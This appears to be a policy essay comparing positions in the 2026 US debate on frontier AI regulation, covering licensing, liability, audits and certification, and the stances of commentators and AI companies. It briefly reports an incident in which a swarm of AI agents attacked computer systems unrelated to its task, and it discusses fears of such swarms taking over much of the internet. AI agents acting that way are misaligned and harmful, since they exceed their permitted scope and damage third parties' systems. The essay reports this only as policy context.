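Ball calls himself a regulation sceptic, but he expects AI to change the world. After leaving the White House in 2025, he told Wiblin that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was above 80% and maybe 90%. He thought such a system was unlikely to turn on humanity. He argued that a power-seeking AI would do better by creating economic value than by fighting, and that connecting AI to the physical world would take a long time.

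Misuse worried him more. He joked that he looked forward to suing al-Qaeda over a pandemic, and said AI companies had some responsibility to reduce such risks. He opposes most regulation because early rules are hard to undo, and nobody yet understands the long-term problems well enough to write good ones. Because his objection is partly about timing, a more competent agency would not fully resolve it.

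Samuel Hammond is an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball also worked. In his 2023 series *AI and Leviathan*, which Ball recommended in *Where We Are Headed, Part II*, Hammond argued that AI would give private people and companies new powers faster than the state could adapt. But in *Ninety-five Theses on AI* (2024), he called oversight of the leading labs prudent. He thought a computing threshold was a light-touch way to identify which companies should test their models and disclose the results. He considered most other proposed AI rules premature or badly designed. Both men doubted that agencies could keep up, but Hammond was more willing than Ball to have the government monitor frontier AI directly.

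Others on the right took the danger much less seriously. Ball complained in *What Should Be Done* that some officials and their allies had spent a year treating state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophic risk. A leaked draft of an executive order had called that risk a "purely speculative suspicion".

Ball's position changed quickly in 2026. In early May, according to Turner Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), he and Kevin Frazier argued that developers could agree to share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. The government then restricted both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and on June 26 Ball wrote that it could require the largest labs to get certified. The two ideas are compatible, since companies could start sharing models at once, while a certification system would take years to build. But in 2025 Ball had wanted certification to be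 voluntary. By June 2026 the alternative was a licensing system with no published standards, which made compulsory certification look much better.

### Libertarian sceptics

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is known for the idea of "permissionless innovation", as the Improve the News Foundation's *Adam Thierer* notes. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies by default, and the government should deal with harms as they appear, mostly under existing law. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would hold off new AI rules, much like the ten-year moratorium on state laws that the Senate dropped in 2025. He has also warned that sweeping controls meant to prevent an AI catastrophe could themselves be dangerous.

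Daniel Lyons of AEI made a more detailed case against licensing in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). He borrowed his colleague Bronwyn Howell's distinction between risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't know what might go wrong. A drug has fixed chemical properties that a regulator can test, but an AI model can behave in unexpected ways across an almost unlimited range of uses. Lyons argued that if developers can't predict their own models' failures, a government certificate would give the public a false sense of security.

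Lyons would rely on companies to police themselves and on lawsuits to punish them when they fail. His example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back Mythos and share it with a small group of companies for cyber defence, which no law required. That is good evidence that a company can act responsibly, but the public needs every company with such a model to do the same. His point about uncertainty also weakens his case for lawsuits, because if nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, a company can't know how much to fear a lawsuit over one.

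Loesel worries about political leverage. He points out that China made internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and added security reviews for public generative AI in 2023. Regulators later began to withhold approval until a model's answers fitted "core socialist values". American courts and the First Amendment would make it much harder to do the same in the United States. But five weeks after Loesel's article, the government shut down Fable 5 with an unpublished letter, which makes his concern look more reasonable.

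Other free-market writers were willing to accept a voluntary review. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout praised the June executive order for rejecting mandatory licensing, but warned that it could still turn into a gatekeeping system that favours incumbents. Neil Chilson, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, liked that the order set a preview period of up to 30 days, down from up to 90 in a leaked draft. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin accepted that governments can regulate how people use AI, but saw structural obstacles to regulating frontier development, which happens all over the world.

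Libertarians are less united on private certification and lawsuits. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* cautiously welcomed the early version of SB 813, partly because its liability shield would spare developers "frivolous lawsuits". But Lyons expects the industry to learn from lawsuits which designs cause harm. The Reason Foundation also feared that private certifiers might acquire government-like powers. It cited FINRA, the private body that oversees stockbrokers. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to FINRA expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight. The foundation would probably not support a law that made certification compulsory.

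### AI safety advocates

Safety advocates agree that catastrophe is a serious possibility but disagree about what to do. Some have wanted several tools from the start. In July 2023, CNAS (2023), a national security think tank, recommended a new regulator that could enforce minimum standards for frontier AI. It also told Congress to consider whether liability law was adequate for systems with opaque internal workings and no agreed standard of reasonable care.

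Advocates of stronger federal rules don't necessarily like how the government has used its power. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued that frontier AI was too consequential for a "laissez-faire" approach, but complained that the administration was blocking releases under "unspecified criteria". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, expects superintelligence built with current methods to be disastrous. For people with that view, licensing models one at a time is at best a step towards stopping development. Team Human, a campaign described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

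Gabriel Weil sees much of the same danger but wants liability to be the main tool. He has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), he called the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

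Audits have become the main point of agreement. Illinois's SB 315, which requires them, had the support of AI safety organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Transformer report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Advocates of licensing can treat audits as a first step, while advocates of liability can use the findings in court. Opponents of a powerful agency can accept audits because a private body conducts them. But audit laws attract this much support partly because they don't settle who can stop a dangerous release, which is the hardest question.

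In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) take a middle position. They would avoid overregulating now while building the government's ability to regulate well later. They share Ball's fear of locking in bad rules, but where he would rely on private bodies because of the government's weaknesses, they want the government to fix those weaknesses before it needs the power to regulate.

### Populists and trial lawyers

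Senator Josh Hawley is often the most visible supporter of lawsuits against AI companies, but he has backed a licensing body, a federal testing programme and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents as well as product liability for AI systems. He distrusts large technology companies more than any particular tool. He can agree most easily with a Democrat like Dick Durbin on lawsuits, because both parties sympathise with a bereaved parent suing a company.

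Some populists are warier of agencies than Hawley is. The Blaze's June 2026 column *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* described federal control as handing AI to the "deep-state bureaucracy", though it conceded that this time Americans might have no choice. Lawsuits avoid some of this problem because a jury decides the case and the President can't overrule the verdict.

Trial lawyers' groups can favor lawsuits without taking a view on superintelligence. The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed SB 813's shield on the grounds that victims would lose their rights, an argument that is just as strong if AI never improves again. Because the harms in cases like *Raine* have already happened, support for lawsuits is easy to justify to people who doubt every forecast about AI. For the same reason, this argument offers little guidance on how to prevent a first catastrophe.

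### The AI companies

Anthropic has moved furthest, from supporting transparency laws in 2025 to asking in June 2026 for a government power to block releases. By then Amodei thought that one or two more years of progress at the same rate would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". But he accepts that regulators often lack the information they need, and he would let authorised private organisations do the testing.

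By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees' access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei added "speed limits" on AI's self-improvement to his principles for legislation. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

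OpenAI has been less consistent. Sam Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but in June 2026 OpenAI rejected giving CAISI the power to block a release. On liability, OpenAI endorsed SB 3444 in April, and Munis reported that a spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced serious risks while still getting the technology to the public. In May, according to the report Miller quotes, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability shield and that some people had taken its silence on that provision as an endorsement. OpenAI's June blueprint then said liability law should not provide "blanket safe harbors".

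The word "blanket" leaves room for a narrower safe harbor. Khan points out that OpenAI states its position on liability as a single principle, which someone would still have to turn into a workable standard. In July, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that a stronger CAISI would shift the emphasis towards preventing harm instead of "relying primarily on accountability afterward". That is reasonable for catastrophic risk, but Lehane does not explain what should happen when a company ignores CAISI's advice.

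On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies had to agree on little to sign it, and Anthropic could do so without giving up its demand for legislation.

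### Do the beliefs explain the tools?

| | How competent are agencies? | How fast will AI move? | How likely is catastrophe? | Preferred tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Too slow and short of experts | Superintelligence probably within 5 to 10 years or a little longer | Misuse is a real risk; rogue AI is unlikely | Private certification, perhaps compulsory |
| Hammond | Likely to fall behind private users of AI | Fast and accelerating | Serious enough to watch the labs | Disclosure and testing by the leading labs |
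| Thierer | Likely to hold back innovation | Too fast for detailed rules | Less worrying than sweeping controls | Existing law, applied after harm |
| Lyons | Unable to certify a model as safe | Too changeable for fixed standards | Real but impossible to estimate | Self-policing and lawsuits |
| Weil | Unlikely to know the best precautions in advance | Uncertain | High enough to justify punitive damages for near misses | Strict liability and compulsory insurance |
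| ARI | Needed, but must have clear criteria | Very fast | Serious | Federal safety rules |
| Hawley | Useful against powerful companies | Fast enough to need new laws now | Serious, alongside present harms | Lawsuits, plus federal testing |
| Amodei | Slow, but necessary | Powerful AI within a year or two if trends continue | Serious and rising | Binding tests with a power to block |
| OpenAI | Promising if Congress strengthens CAISI | Early signs of AI improving itself | Severe enough for compulsory evaluation | Federal tests and audits, with no power to block |

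Beliefs about how fast AI will improve explain the least about which tool each camp prefers. Ball and Amodei both expect very fast progress. Ball sees this as a reason to avoid fixed government standards, which would soon be out of date, while Amodei sees it as a reason to act before the danger outpaces the law. Both inferences make sense, because fast progress makes an agency more likely to make mistakes and makes its delays more dangerous.

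People's views on agencies and catastrophe explain more about which tool they prefer, but only when considered together. Suppose a licence review costs $15 million and might prevent a disaster that would do $10 billion of harm. Three people could judge the review as follows.

| | Chance of the disaster | Share of disasters the review would prevent | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the danger | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $0.5 million |
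| Doubts the agency | 1% | 10% | $10 million |
| Doubts neither | 1% | 50% | $50 million |

Only the last person would pay for the review. The other two would oppose a licensing law but disagree about everything else. A review by a private auditor who could prevent 40% of disasters would be worth $40 million to the person who doubts the agency, while even a perfect review would be worth only $1 million to the person who doubts the danger.

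Ball and Thierer both distrust broad rules written in advance. With Greg Lukianoff of the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, they wrote an essay on how state bills against AI discrimination might violate the First Amendment. But Ball thinks the most dangerous systems may need a new institution, while Thierer would mostly use existing laws.

Weil and Amodei both believe frontier AI is dangerous, but they disagree about whether anyone can measure the danger before a system fails. Amodei thinks evaluators can learn enough from testing today's models to justify holding some back. Weil doubts this, so he wants to put a price on the risk and let developers choose their precautions. Their positions are closer than this suggests, because Weil's insurance requirement is a kind of licence that an insurer can refuse.

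Lyons and Weil both favour lawsuits over licensing, but for different reasons. Lyons wants courts to reinforce habits he thinks responsible companies already have, while Weil wants them to impose damages large enough to change what companies build. Ordinary negligence suits might satisfy Lyons, but Weil thinks they would not make companies pay for most of the catastrophic risk.

Some of these disagreements shrank in 2026, as Ball became open to compulsory certification and Amodei to private evaluators. Ball noted in June that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all shown some support for the broad idea of independent verification. One safety commentator wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that OpenAI's plan could become a "Minimum Viable Deal" if the details were good. Much of the remaining dispute is over who can stop a release and what happens to state law.

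These beliefs don't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic prefer different tools. Both companies expect AI to speed up its own development, worry about loss of control and want a stronger CAISI, but only Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a model. OpenAI may sincerely object to a single gatekeeper, but a company that simply wanted to keep control of its releases would raise the same objection.

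### How much do interests explain?

The oldest suspicion about licensing is that leading companies support it to keep out competitors. Lyons recalled Altman's 2023 testimony in favour of licensing alongside the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". By 2026, however, OpenAI opposed the power to block, even though it was still one of the largest developers. A desire to keep rivals out can't explain both positions, unless OpenAI came to think that licensing would hurt it more than its rivals.

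The suspicion is more plausible for Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of progress might protect its lead. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting someone with that much at stake decide the pace. Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, although their companies were not in the lead. That is only weak evidence of sincerity, because companies that are behind would gain if the leader slowed down.

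The recall of Fable 5, two days after Amodei asked for a power to block releases, is a better test. Anthropic stood by the idea that day, but reversing so soon would have been embarrassing. By November the company had had plenty of time to reconsider, and Amodei asked for even stricter rules. This is fairly good evidence that belief matters to Anthropic's position, since the policy had already cost it money.

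Anthropic's beliefs are hard to separate from its interests, because it can believe what it says and also benefit from saying it. Amodei writes that many people joined the company because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. A reputation for caution therefore helps Anthropic hire.

Self-interest explains OpenAI's conduct on liability quite well. The company faces more than a dozen private suits as well as suits from states, so a liability shield could be worth a lot to it, although the one in SB 3444 covered only the largest disasters. OpenAI disavowed that shield within about a month, after public outrage, and no new evidence about AI risk from that month obviously explains the change. Most likely, defending the shield had become too politically damaging.

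Ball had expected the industry to support a liability shield. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, an article on the California State Senate's website, he called a federal standard protecting developers from most liability the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to rally behind. Instead, Anthropic attacked the Illinois shield as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and OpenAI backed away from it. Even someone who knows the companies well can be wrong to assume they will favor less liability, because a company also has an interest in its reputation with legislators and the public.

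Ball's ties matter most to his proposals on certification. Compulsory verification would create customers for organisations like Fathom, which he says he is affiliated with. A safe harbor would help OpenAI, which he was about to join when he published his June essay. He disclosed both ties. The OpenAI job is a weak explanation for the core of his plan, because he had published it more than a year earlier. He also included a safe harbor in his list of possible rewards even though OpenAI had just rejected blanket safe harbors. The tie to Fathom goes back to the original proposal, so it is harder to rule out as an influence.

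Fathom itself has a more direct stake, because it told California's legislators that it was likely to qualify as a certifier. Yet it kept supporting SB 813 after the bill lost its liability shield. That is consistent with believing in independent verification, but also with mainly wanting the state to recognise verifiers. A better test would be whether Fathom supports random assignment of auditors and independent checks on their work, which would make the market less comfortable for auditors.

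Trial lawyers have an equally plain financial interest. They commonly take about a third of what they win, so a $1 billion award could bring them more than $300 million, while a safe harbor could leave them with nothing. The Consumer Attorneys dropped their opposition to SB 813 after legislators removed the shield. Either concern for victims or concern for fees would explain that, so we can't tell which mattered more. The neutral staff of the Judiciary Committee reached much the same conclusion about the shield, so the lawyers' financial interest isn't a reason to dismiss their criticism of it.

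Interests seem to best explain what each group refuses to accept. Lawyers resist liability shields, and OpenAI resists a veto over its products. Beliefs better explain why positions changed after Mythos and the summer's incidents, and why scholars such as Weil and Thierer propose such different rules.

### What evidence would change their minds?

Ball's position gives agencies the clearest test to meet. If CAISI published a good safety standard, revised it as fast as the technology changed and kept its experts through a change of leadership, his case for private bodies would be much weaker. It would also weaken if the first Illinois audits in 2028 found no problems at any company and a second team then found serious failures at the same companies. His low estimate of the danger from rogue AI should rise if systems keep attacking outside targets despite better safeguards.

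A better agency would do little to persuade Thierer or Lyons, because they also doubt that officials need to act before harm occurs. Lyons's argument depends on companies holding back dangerous models without a legal duty to do so. If a developer found a serious danger in its own tests and released the model anyway, that would be strong evidence against his argument. Careful experiments on how much a model helps novices with dangerous biology could also narrow the dispute about risk before any attack occurs.

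Supporters of licensing should pay most attention to how the federal government uses the powers it already has. The documents that Protect Democracy is seeking might show whether officials acted on technical evidence when they restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Evidence that officials used safety as a pretext to punish a company would strengthen the case for narrow powers and quick access to a court. If the documents show instead that CAISI found a real danger that Anthropic had missed, Cato Institute writers who expect an AI regulator to punish politically disfavoured companies would face a stronger counterargument.

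Weil's plan depends on near misses and how courts treat them. If serious failures of AI systems rarely lead to lawsuits, or if appeals courts keep cutting punitive damages to a small multiple of the harm, developers will have little reason to fear the awards he proposes. Evaluations that reliably predicted later failures would also undermine his main reason for preferring liability, as he more or less concedes.

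The suits against OpenAI are an early test of liability, the populists' favourite tool. If the company settles and changes its products, Hawley can say that lawsuits work. If it pays and changes nothing, he can turn to the other bills he already has, but the trial lawyers would still collect their fees and might see no reason to reconsider their support for liability.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that nobody could build AI safely, the belief that would change his policy most. Reports from Anthropic's embedded evaluators could move him toward that belief, or toward thinking that slower progress is no longer necessary. OpenAI's plan will face its hardest test if Congress adopts it and a developer then releases a model despite publishing a serious warning about it from CAISI.
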